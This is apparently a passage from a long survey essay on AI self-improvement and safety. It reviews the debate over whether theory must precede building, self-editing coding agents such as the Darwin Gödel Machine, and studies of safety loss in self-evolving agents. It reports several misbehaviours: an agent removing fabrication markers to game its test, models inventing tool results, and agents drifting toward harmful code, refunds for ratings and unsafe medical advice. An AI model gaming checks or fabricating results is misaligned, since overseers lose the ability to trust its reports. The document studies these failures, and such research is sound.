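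They propose comparing every new version with the original. If the tolerance is η and the measurements are accurate to within ε, no score can fall more than η + 2ε below where it started, however many changes the gate accepts. In 30 runs in which a language model edited prompts and the gate checked only the average, the score in some category fell in 13 while the average rose, and the loss never showed in the final version. When the gate used the original as a fixed standard, this happened in none of 30 runs, but the gate accepted fewer changes.

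This gate comes closest of these to preserving a goal, because a category can be a safety check, such as refusing harmful requests. It preserves the agent's behavior on that category's test items. If the agent sees its results on those items, it may also learn to fit the items themselves. Hamm and Zhang therefore proposed hiding the items and telling the agent only whether the gate accepted each change.

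Very small error probabilities are useful here because the makers need their measurements to be right for every sequence of answers the gate could give. Over 1,000 rounds with at most ten acceptances, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and each could lead the agent to propose something different. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one average score to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 examples for a single version, and roughly 300,000 to cover every sequence.

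More data doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed, a time limit makes the test score rise as the true score falls. For example, the first program might solve 100 tasks correctly but too slowly to get any credit. Each update then solves one more task quickly and gives up on another. After 50 updates, the test score would have risen from 0 to 50 and the true score would have fallen from 100 to 50. Occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss, but someone would have to suspect that time was the problem to try this.

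A self-modifying agent also changes its own circumstances. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built on SGM's gate and pointed out that most guarantees assume tasks and judges that don't depend on the agent. An agent that produces its own training data and helps build its own tests breaks this assumption. A guarantee's conclusion may still be true, he noted, but it is no longer certified. He added a correction for how an agent's changes alter its tasks, but his live coding experiments left out the part of the design that applied SGM's gate to the agent's own code, because it took too long to run.

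*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring the tasks an agent receives for changes. If the tasks change materially, the organisation running the agent can stop automatically accepting updates, collect new tests or have people review each update. The paper warns that monitoring can miss subtle changes. Monitoring also can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the agent becoming able to do something that none of its tests allowed.

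## Must the theory be complete before anything is built?

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, part of an online debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) suggested that careful testing might be enough. If every AI project agreed that the danger was very serious, he wrote, each would isolate its AIs, test their values and slow down enough to track their progress. Yudkowsky replied that tests would not be enough, because the AI would later act under different conditions. He argued that its values had to be exactly right and survive a billion changes, and that nobody had the mathematics to ensure either. Without it, he thought, even the best-intentioned developers would fail.

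Hanson asked why watching AIs as they passed through the human level would reveal nothing about their later values. He also asked why it wouldn't be enough to persuade most researchers that the problem was hard, so that they would help solve it and hold off until they had a solution.

### Why understanding should come first

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, an essay from the same debate. He recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't be what makes the network work. He listed five popular plans for building an AI without understanding intelligence:

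- run neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough to think
- fill a computer with common-sense facts
- copy a human brain piece by piece
- evolve an AI with a huge amount of computing power

He expected the last two to work eventually, but someone who succeeded this way would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome. He compared such researchers to alchemists, who memorised what acids do and thought that making gold was merely difficult. Chemistry later made many things easier and showed which hopes were unfounded.

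Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that the record of great insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky thought this confused whether a compact theory exists with whether anyone would find it in time. A later reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat the alternatives. The reader was right that such algorithms can be capable, and the leading AIs of 2026 are trained networks. But Yudkowsky had already allowed that people might build a powerful AI without understanding it, and his complaint was that they couldn't know what it would do.

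*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008, gives a more personal reason. In late 2002 he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997, so far as it made sense at all, would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does nothing to reduce it, and that someone who doesn't know the rules can't estimate the penalty for not knowing them. He decided that only the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe" could have saved his earlier self.

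One reader pointed out that such a rule could have delayed the water-wheel. Applying the rule requires some evidence of hidden dangers, and Yudkowsky thought he had it. He told another reader that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked automatically fatal, and that other AI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. Whether he was right about these problems matters more than the rule does.

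### Chess on a computer the size of Jupiter

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, made the case more technically in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), written for MIRI's summer fundraiser. He looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and the AI had a very simple goal.

His main comparison was with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe concluded correctly that the machine was a hoax with a person hidden inside. But one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly:

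1. List every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until every possible game has ended.
2. Score each finished game 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins.
3. Work backwards. When it is White's turn, a position is worth the highest score among the positions White can move to. When it is Black's turn, it is worth the lowest.
4. Choose the move that leads to the best score for the side that is playing.

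No computer could finish the first step, but the method defines what programmers are trying to approximate. Forty-six years later, Deep Blue searched part of this tree and used rules of thumb for the rest. Soares argued that someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program, and that someone who couldn't program a safe AI on a computer the size of Jupiter likewise doesn't yet understand the problem well enough to build one on an ordinary computer.

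Soares then imagined giving the Jupiter-sized computer the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Researchers know in principle how to make a program maximise a score that comes out of an indestructible box. The program can treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that don't fit its observations and acts on the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to simpler ones. It uses only the score each guess predicts, so it doesn't need any information about what goes on inside the guess.

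Diamonds don't come with a score, so the program must count them by finding the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. It must still recognize those atoms after it learns that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. If the box can be broken, the program may rig the score, as AIXI might.

Soares wanted the concepts that come from working out these ideal methods, though he did not expect anyone to run them. Probability theory had supplied concepts of this kind, which let engineers say when a learning algorithm should succeed and when it should fail. Mathematicians had run into paradoxes about chance for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov put the subject on firm foundations. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church also worked out a theory of computation before practical computers existed.

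He also gave an example of what happens without such concepts. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. One solution ignored the capacitors on the board, which human designers would have used. It turned the board's tracks into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers would have missed this problem if they had tested their designs on a simulated board that left out radio waves because they hadn't thought to include them. Soares called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient".

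Soares asked for less than a complete theory of the whole AI. He wanted researchers to understand how the search for solutions works and why it should produce only acceptable ones, and he also expected them to test the result.

The chess comparison only partly supports Soares. Poe's ignorance would have stopped him from writing a chess program, but people often build working things without a theory. Steam engines ran for more than a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain what limits their efficiency. Soares knew that neural networks were advancing without much theory, but his claim was about reliability. Boiler explosions in the history of steam partly support that claim.

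### The 40 per cent chance

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala questioned the whole plan in January 2013. They thought the institute should also work on heuristic approaches, which might make an AI safer without a full theory of why they worked. They thought a measure with a fair chance of working was better than a perfect theory that arrived too late.

Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40 per cent chance of working, and that he was confident their real chance was zero. He argued that someone who is satisfied with 40 per cent will never examine a design closely enough to discover that its chance of failure is nearly 100 per cent instead of 60. His example was the way small errors accumulate over a billion self-modifications. Designers who want near-certainty have to ask about the billionth change, and so find the flaw, while those who want only a fair chance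 of success may never ask. On this view, the strict standard is useful even to someone who would settle for less, because no weaker standard would expose the mistake.

The AI researcher Vladimir Nesov had made a similar argument in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Suppose you have found the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key and hope to improve your chances by finding ten more at the last minute. Those ten bits would raise your chance of guessing the rest about a thousandfold, from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰, but it would still be less than one in a trillion.

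Nesov thought that someone who *knew* that a plan had a 1 per cent chance of working should use it if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. He did not consider the usual "maybe it will work" to be an estimate. He also doubted that anyone would ever know that the chance was 1 per cent, because a person who understood the problem that well could probably raise it to 99 per cent.

These arguments make a good case for scrutiny, but they don't show that any particular proposal is hopeless. An engineer can estimate a 40 per cent chance of success after years of looking for flaws, and a critic who says the true chance is zero has to name the flaw. Yudkowsky could name one in methods where every change brings a new risk of losing the goal, but not every safety measure works that way. A strict standard can also be dangerous, because people who have a proof may stop looking for what it leaves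 out, as Karnofsky feared.

The comparison with a key is also doubtful because an AI whose values are 90 per cent right might still produce a tolerable world, whereas a key that is 90 per cent right opens nothing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay expected a range of outcomes, some better than others. Yudkowsky described a blank wall that one either gets over or doesn't, with no credit for doing better than one's rivals. He believed that losing or distorting a single human value could make the difference between utopia and dystopia. If he was wrong, partial measures are worth much more than he thought.

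### Would a careful team lose the race?

Fox and Sotala also expected other teams to build an AI before the institute did. The institute was almost alone in working on a theory of friendliness, but it was not ahead in building an AI. A team that accepts any design that works has more options than one that accepts only designs it can prove safe.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had put this to Yudkowsky in 2008. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It was therefore unlikely to build the first powerful AI, and its safe design would be of little use if another team's AI had already killed everyone. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, even if that only reduced the chance of it killing everyone from almost certain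 to probable. He also thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let f be the chance that the careful team finishes first, a the chance that its AI is friendly, and b the chance that a rival's AI is friendly. The chance of a good outcome is

fa + (1 − f)b

With f at 1 per cent, a at 90 per cent and b at 1 per cent, the total chance of a friendly AI is about 1.9 per cent. Doubling the careful team's chance of winning (f) raises this to 2.8 per cent. Tripling the chance that the rivals' AI is friendly (b) raises it to 3.9 per cent, so Legg's strategy does better. But if b is practically zero and easy precautions don't raise it, only f and a matter. Nesov made a similar argument in reply to Legg, saying that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

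As a compromise, another commenter suggested that a team that knows more about friendliness than its rivals should work on the theory for as long as it can still beat them, and then build. This makes sense if partial knowledge helps and if the team can tell how close its rivals are to building. Yudkowsky rejected the approach because he thought people who were also worrying about a deadline would never see what the problem required. He also had a more hopeful reason for ignoring rivals. He wrote that "there really is an upper bound" on how smart someone can be and still be stupid enough to build a dangerous AI, so anyone clever enough to build one would probably become clever enough to see the danger and stop.

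A reader answered that intelligent people can have different values, or work for institutions that push them to take risks they would not take alone. Later events support this reader, because understanding the danger has not been enough to make capable researchers stop. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. OpenAI is still building more powerful AIs, though Pachocki said it would hold back further scaling as needed.

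Fox and Sotala also argued that even a provably friendly design would contain errors once people built it. It would need the same tests, limits and off-switches as any other AI, so somebody had to develop them. This is hard to deny, and Soares accepts much of it when he insists on testing. The argument gives both sides a reason to work on ordinary safeguards, but it doesn't show that safeguards would be enough without the theory.

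### Which AI would the theory describe?

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who took part in the 2013 discussion of the tiling paper, worried that MIRI was studying the wrong model of a self-improving AI. He wrote that one could also model such an AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. Unless MIRI had a reason to prefer its own model, he argued, that model might be one of ten billion candidates, and work on it would almost certainly be irrelevant. He guessed that the first general AI would resemble a human mind, with many specialised parts and no mathematically defined goal.

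Sinick believed that experiments would narrow the possibilities much faster than theory. The first bridge-builders faced trillions of combinations of design and material. When they found that a material was too weak, they could rule out every combination that used it. Sinick preferred to put off work on the safety of general AI until people had a better idea of what it would look like.

Yudkowsky answered that an imperfect theory can still be useful, unlike a wrong guess at a password. Nobody can build AIXI, for example, but it let people state precisely what was wrong with it. The tiling paper was meant as a similar starting point. He would also have found it interesting if someone had shown how an economy could build another economy while keeping certain basic prices fixed.

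This answers the figure of ten billion, because models share features and a result about one can apply to many. It doesn't show that the results would apply to the AIs people went on to build. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the same discussion, thought that most of the problems MIRI worked on were obstacles to any advanced AI, friendly or not, so he expected other researchers to solve them while building one.

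In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside the organisation, to assess three of MIRI's papers. Soares (2016) quoted and answered them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer thought that the logical difficulties of self-trust were unlikely to affect practical AIs, and that people were unlikely to understand deeply how such AIs reason. A second expected future AIs to use logic when it helped but not to be based on proofs. A third noted that one paper was motivated by self-updating programs but did not include a test of its method on any.

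Soares agreed with much of this, including that advanced AIs would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best available language for describing what programs do. But he argued that the theory was still relevant to AIs that use heuristics. A heuristic usually approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation will probably not work well either.

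Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human AI (make it act in humanity's interests) without understanding it. He saw no dispute about how likely people were to understand the first such AIs if things went on as they were. He also thought it was easier than his critics did to influence, through basic research, which kind of AI came first.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, similarly doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the AIs people would build. He saw more promise in training AIs to reason in ways that humans approve of.

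The critics have been right so far about the theory's influence. The first AIs to rival experts across many fields were trained networks, and MIRI's theorems played no visible part in their design. This does not settle how hard it is to align a much more powerful AI of the same kind, and if theory is necessary, the fact that nobody used it would be a reason for alarm.

### Learning from early systems

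Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and former director of research at the Singularity Institute, wrote the best-known attack on the institute's position in 2010. He used the name "the Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a proof of friendliness will very probably end the human race. He found no good argument for it, and wrote that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He proposed building early AIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and studying how they think and behave. He expected a theory of safe AI to come from those experiments, and people could then decide what to do next.

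In the forum discussion that followed, one participant replied by assigning a value of 1 to successful AI development, −1,000,000 to the end of humanity and 0 to stopping. If development has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, its expected value is about −9,999. Even someone who gives this argument only a 1 per cent chance of being right should put the value at about −99, so stopping still looks better.

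The result depends on numbers that nobody can measure, and another participant thought the first 1 per cent was a hundred to a thousand times too high. The calculation also assumes that when one researcher stops, everyone does. If others carry on, a cautious researcher who stops may only hand the lead to a reckless one.

Engineers learned to build most things by Goertzel's method, which depends on surviving the mistakes. Suppose people need to see ten serious failures before they understand a new kind of AI. These risks also compound, so a 90 per cent chance of surviving each failure means only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. The early failures would probably be the mildest, since AI toddlers and household robots can't do much harm. But lessons from a weak AI may not apply to a strong one, which is the problem of context change again.

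Speed matters for the same reason. If developers take three months to find a fault, correct it and test the result, they get about twenty attempts in five years and none in five weeks. Hanson saw that much of Yudkowsky's case depended on speed. As he summarised it, Yudkowsky expected a single AI to go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks, with no chance for others to intervene. Observing its values while it was weak would tell them little about its values once it was strong. Anyone who believed this had little choice but to design a clean theoretical structure whose values were almost provably predictable.

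Hanson did not believe that a single project could get far ahead of the rest, because he expected AIs to improve mainly by accumulating a great deal of useful content, which many companies would share. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He also thought developers could meanwhile test for harm, buy insurance against it and slow down when test results worried them. Yudkowsky replied that even if no AI outpaced the others, all of them together could still outpace humanity. In a public debate in 2011, Hanson said there was a small chance of a sudden local takeover, and that it was worth having some people work on it.

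How quickly AI would improve was still an open question in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky had named such a proof in advance as a dangerous threshold. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, described the worry that AIs able to make such leaps in mathematics would soon make them in AI research, and that a very fast rise would defeat present safety methods. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but not that the danger had increased. He thought it lucky that AIs had become superhuman researchers before they could act independently across the real world. However, he was writing three days after the proof, which was too soon for an effect on AI research to appear.

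### From theory to a halt

MIRI no longer expects to finish the theory in time. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better. MIRI still wants understanding to come before building, but it had once hoped to do both before anyone else did, and it now depends on persuading everyone else to wait.

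Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the case against building without understanding. It argues that companies grow their AIs instead of designing them, and that engineers understand the training procedure but not the network it produces. The title of one chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", recalls Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison.

AI companies answer that they don't have to get everything right at the first attempt. Their reasoning, as described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, is that progress has come through many successive models, so researchers can find problems in one and correct them in the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, defended this approach in *Alignment is not solved*. He had become nervous in 2025, when models trained heavily by reward began to cheat and deceive, but later models behaved much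 better after fairly simple changes to their training. He concluded that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

Leike argues that people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They can check its work because it will be working at their level in their own field. If humans could eventually have solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, so can this AI. He expects the AI to develop through a series of small improvements, so safeguards can improve alongside it.

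This is Goertzel's proposal with the AI doing much of the research, and it depends on the same two assumptions. Leike acknowledged both. He wrote that recursive self-improvement has begun and may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Current methods also rely on people being able to read and understand a model's output. Once people can't do this, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He called this the hard part of the problem and said nobody had solved it.

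Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this strategy an early trial in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, their AI agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and spent about half an hour training a model with it. They tried to raise the model's scores on safety tests without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that people already know how to measure, so that an objective test could decide whether a correction worked. The results are good evidence that trial and error can correct such faults, but Yudkowsky mainly feared faults that no test had been designed to find.

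One reader of Leike's essay doubted that AIs doing research would catch one another's mistakes as human scientists do. Human groups work independently and make different errors, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If five independent reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000. If they are copies of one model and share a blind spot, all five may miss it 20 per cent of the time.

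Other supporters of the experimental approach are also worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes alignment as improving along with ability, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Steady improvement is good news only if people can tolerate the faults that remain at each stage.

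In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why the last stage is different. Developers can study and correct an AI's behaviour in safe situations as often as they like. But its motives must also hold in dangerous situations, where it could go rogue and succeed, and where a failure may leave nobody able to correct it. Developers therefore need both repeated testing and some reason to think that good behaviour in safe situations will carry over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith did not ask for a complete theory in Yudkowsky's sense, but such a reason would have to include some account of how trained AIs generalise.

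Powerful AIs may help to develop the theory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reported that Resolution, an AI safety start-up, used AI agents to put a difficult theorem in geometry, the resolution of singularities, into a form that a computer can check. The theorem underlies a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, and Resolution hopes to use it to study when they generalise well. A researcher and the agents wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean code in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

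The result is only a foundation for a theory of generalisation. But it weakens the demand that theory come before anything is built, because AIs that nobody fully understands produced the result, though Lean checked their work.

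## What have trained and self-editing systems shown?

The strongest AI systems of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are trained neural networks, a kind of AI Yudkowsky warned against in a 2008 chapter. Researchers have also built programs that edit their own code and keep the versions that do well in tests. This method is close to directed evolution, which he included in a 2004 list of ways to wipe out the human species. Researchers can therefore check parts of his argument by experiment.

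### Did Yudkowsky expect neural networks to fail?

His complaint that neural networks are opaque was about safety, and it could be right however powerful they became. But he also wrote about their prospects, and in essays of 2007 and 2008 he made fun of people outside the field who thought neural networks were a revolutionary idea. The idea was three decades old, he wrote, and there was "Still no general intelligence." He thought the usual artificial network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and he saw no reason why a network should be intelligent just because it was parallel and interconnected like a brain.

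Readers later disagreed about what these remarks meant. One critic thought Yudkowsky had been wrong, because nobody who expected neural networks to succeed would have made these remarks. A defender answered that the networks of 2007 had not produced the later breakthroughs, which also needed better designs and much faster computers. On this reading, Yudkowsky was mocking people who expected intelligence to appear even though they didn't know how it would. He had, after all, praised a robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders knew what each one did.

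The critic replied that this example made the case worse, because Yudkowsky liked networks that people understood, and nobody understood the ones that succeeded. The defender eventually accepted that this was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of what would work, though not necessarily of what would be safe.

The defender had also suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks because he thought them dangerous. The critic replied that in that case he could have said nothing, or published a coded fingerprint of his prediction and revealed the text later. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is a good forecaster, and that a good forecaster would leave such a record one time in five and a bad one never would. Finding no record lowers that chance to 44 per cent. The missing record is therefore only slight evidence against Yudkowsky,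 and what he did write matters more.

Other readers contrasted him with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected AI to advance with computing power. In 1988 Moravec predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. Yudkowsky later said Moravec had predicted it for 2010, but one reader found no sign of that prediction in Moravec's book.

The critics seem right that Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. That is a reason to trust him less about which methods lead to powerful AI, but it does not refute his claim that such methods are unsafe. His claim is more urgent now that neural networks have succeeded, because the field depends on the techniques he thought unsuitable.

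### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test because they thought most changes to an AI could not, in practice, be proved beneficial. An extra tool, for example, may help one language model and confuse another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

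1. Choose a parent from an archive of working agents.
2. Give a language model the record of a task the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

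w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be selected. The search therefore keeps returning to agents that perform poorly at first but may produce better descendants.

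The original agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

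Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. The system kept working because it discarded the broken agents and could go back to any earlier one in its archive. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each working version replaced the last, the best score was only 23 per cent. But it is obvious when an agent can no longer edit code, and Yudkowsky was worried about damage that doesn't show up in a test.

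In a separate run, the language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that avoided this. Their software put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran, and treated the same markers in the model's own text as a sign of fabrication. One agent soon gamed the test, getting a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. With the markers gone, the model could keep fabricating results undetected. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating.

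The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they saw more of this gaming when they left the code visible. The gaming closely resembles a case in Eurisko some forty years earlier, when a rule got a high score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. Selection favours whatever raises the score, so gaming can arise without any intent to deceive. In this case, people could read the change and see what was wrong.

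Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolation with time limits, and cited Yudkowsky's chapter when discussing the risks. They warned that if the tests left out something important, such as safety, the process could make the problem worse with each generation.

But their experiment couldn't show whether a goal survives self-modification. The agents rewrote their tools and routines, but the language model and the selection procedure stayed fixed, so any goals the model had learned in training didn't change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

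### High scores and weak descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents on the assumption that an agent that does well now will tend to produce better agents later. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this is only weakly true. They measured the correlation between an agent's guiding score and the best score among its descendants, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For a similar program called SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Squared, these correlations mean that the guiding score accounts for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in the best descendant's score.

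The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

promise of an agent = tests passed by its clade / tests taken by its clade

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 50, while agent B passes 6 of 10 and its descendants pass 20 of 50. The machine is more likely to build on A, despite its lower score, because A and its descendants (its clade) together passed 57 per cent of their tests, compared with 43 per cent for B's clade. The clade's pass rate correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

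They then gave each program the same starting agent and up to 800 test runs:

| Program | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the last two programs' scores differ by only two tasks, so the saving in computing time is the clearer result. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

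Wang and colleagues also proved that a program that knew the true promise of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated with no lasting effects, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. These assumptions fit a coding agent developed in isolation, but they exclude the failures Yudkowsky feared, in which one bad version does permanent harm before anyone can choose another.

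A programming test measures skill directly, yet an agent's score correlated only weakly with the skill of its later versions. This finding doesn't cover goals, but a good result on a safety test may be no better a guide to how safely an agent's descendants will behave.

### What happens to safe behaviour?

Programming benchmarks don't measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests after it has improved itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked at four things an agent can change: its language model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task). They called harmful side effects of such changes "misevolution".

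In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software tasks for three rounds and saved a summary of what it had learned. In another, a program spent 20 rounds revising a workflow to solve more programming exercises. Before and after, Shao and colleagues asked the agents to write harmful code:

| What changed | Result | Before | After | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
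| Memory | wrote working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | wrote working harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent was warned to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the workflow was warned to pay attention to safety when combining answers. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original behaviour. The revised workflow looked harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them. But it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

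An agent could also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong thing. A customer-service agent behaved well until about round 60 of a 100-round simulation, then became unsafe. It had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. In a medical example, an agent's memory showed that reassurance had pleased earlier patients, and the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. In tests of this kind, leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60 per cent of cases when they had the memories, and in none when they did not.

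When models trained themselves on their own programming exercises, their safety scores gradually fell over 200 steps, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before the self-training.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that this kind of comparison doesn't prove that self-improvement caused the failures, because some may have happened by chance or for other reasons. The objection is fair for the tool experiments. In one, agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, but they might have written equally unsafe code without reusing anything. The objection is weaker for the memory experiments, where the same models made none of the errors without memories.

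*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in safety among agents that learned only from harmless tasks, in a simulated household and on websites. Every 20 steps in the household, researchers measured how often an agent carried out harmful requests. The rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

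*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the general danger with a calculation. If an agent loses 1 per cent of its remaining safety in each generation, it will have lost about 40 per cent after 50 generations, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. This is Yudkowsky's formula with a large p, not a measurement. The experiments found less regular patterns, none of which fits a constant chance of error per step well. Safety fell gradually in the self-trained models, suddenly in the refund agent, and early in the agents learning from household tasks.

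### A model that teaches itself

AI companies often train a model on text that another model wrote. In self-distillation, a model learns from itself. As teacher, it sees a prompt with some extra text. As student, it sees only the prompt and learns to predict the words that the teacher would have chosen. For an answer y to a prompt x, with extra text f, one version of this training reduces

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

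Here π gives the model's probability for each possible next word, and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. L is zero when the extra text makes no difference. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher.

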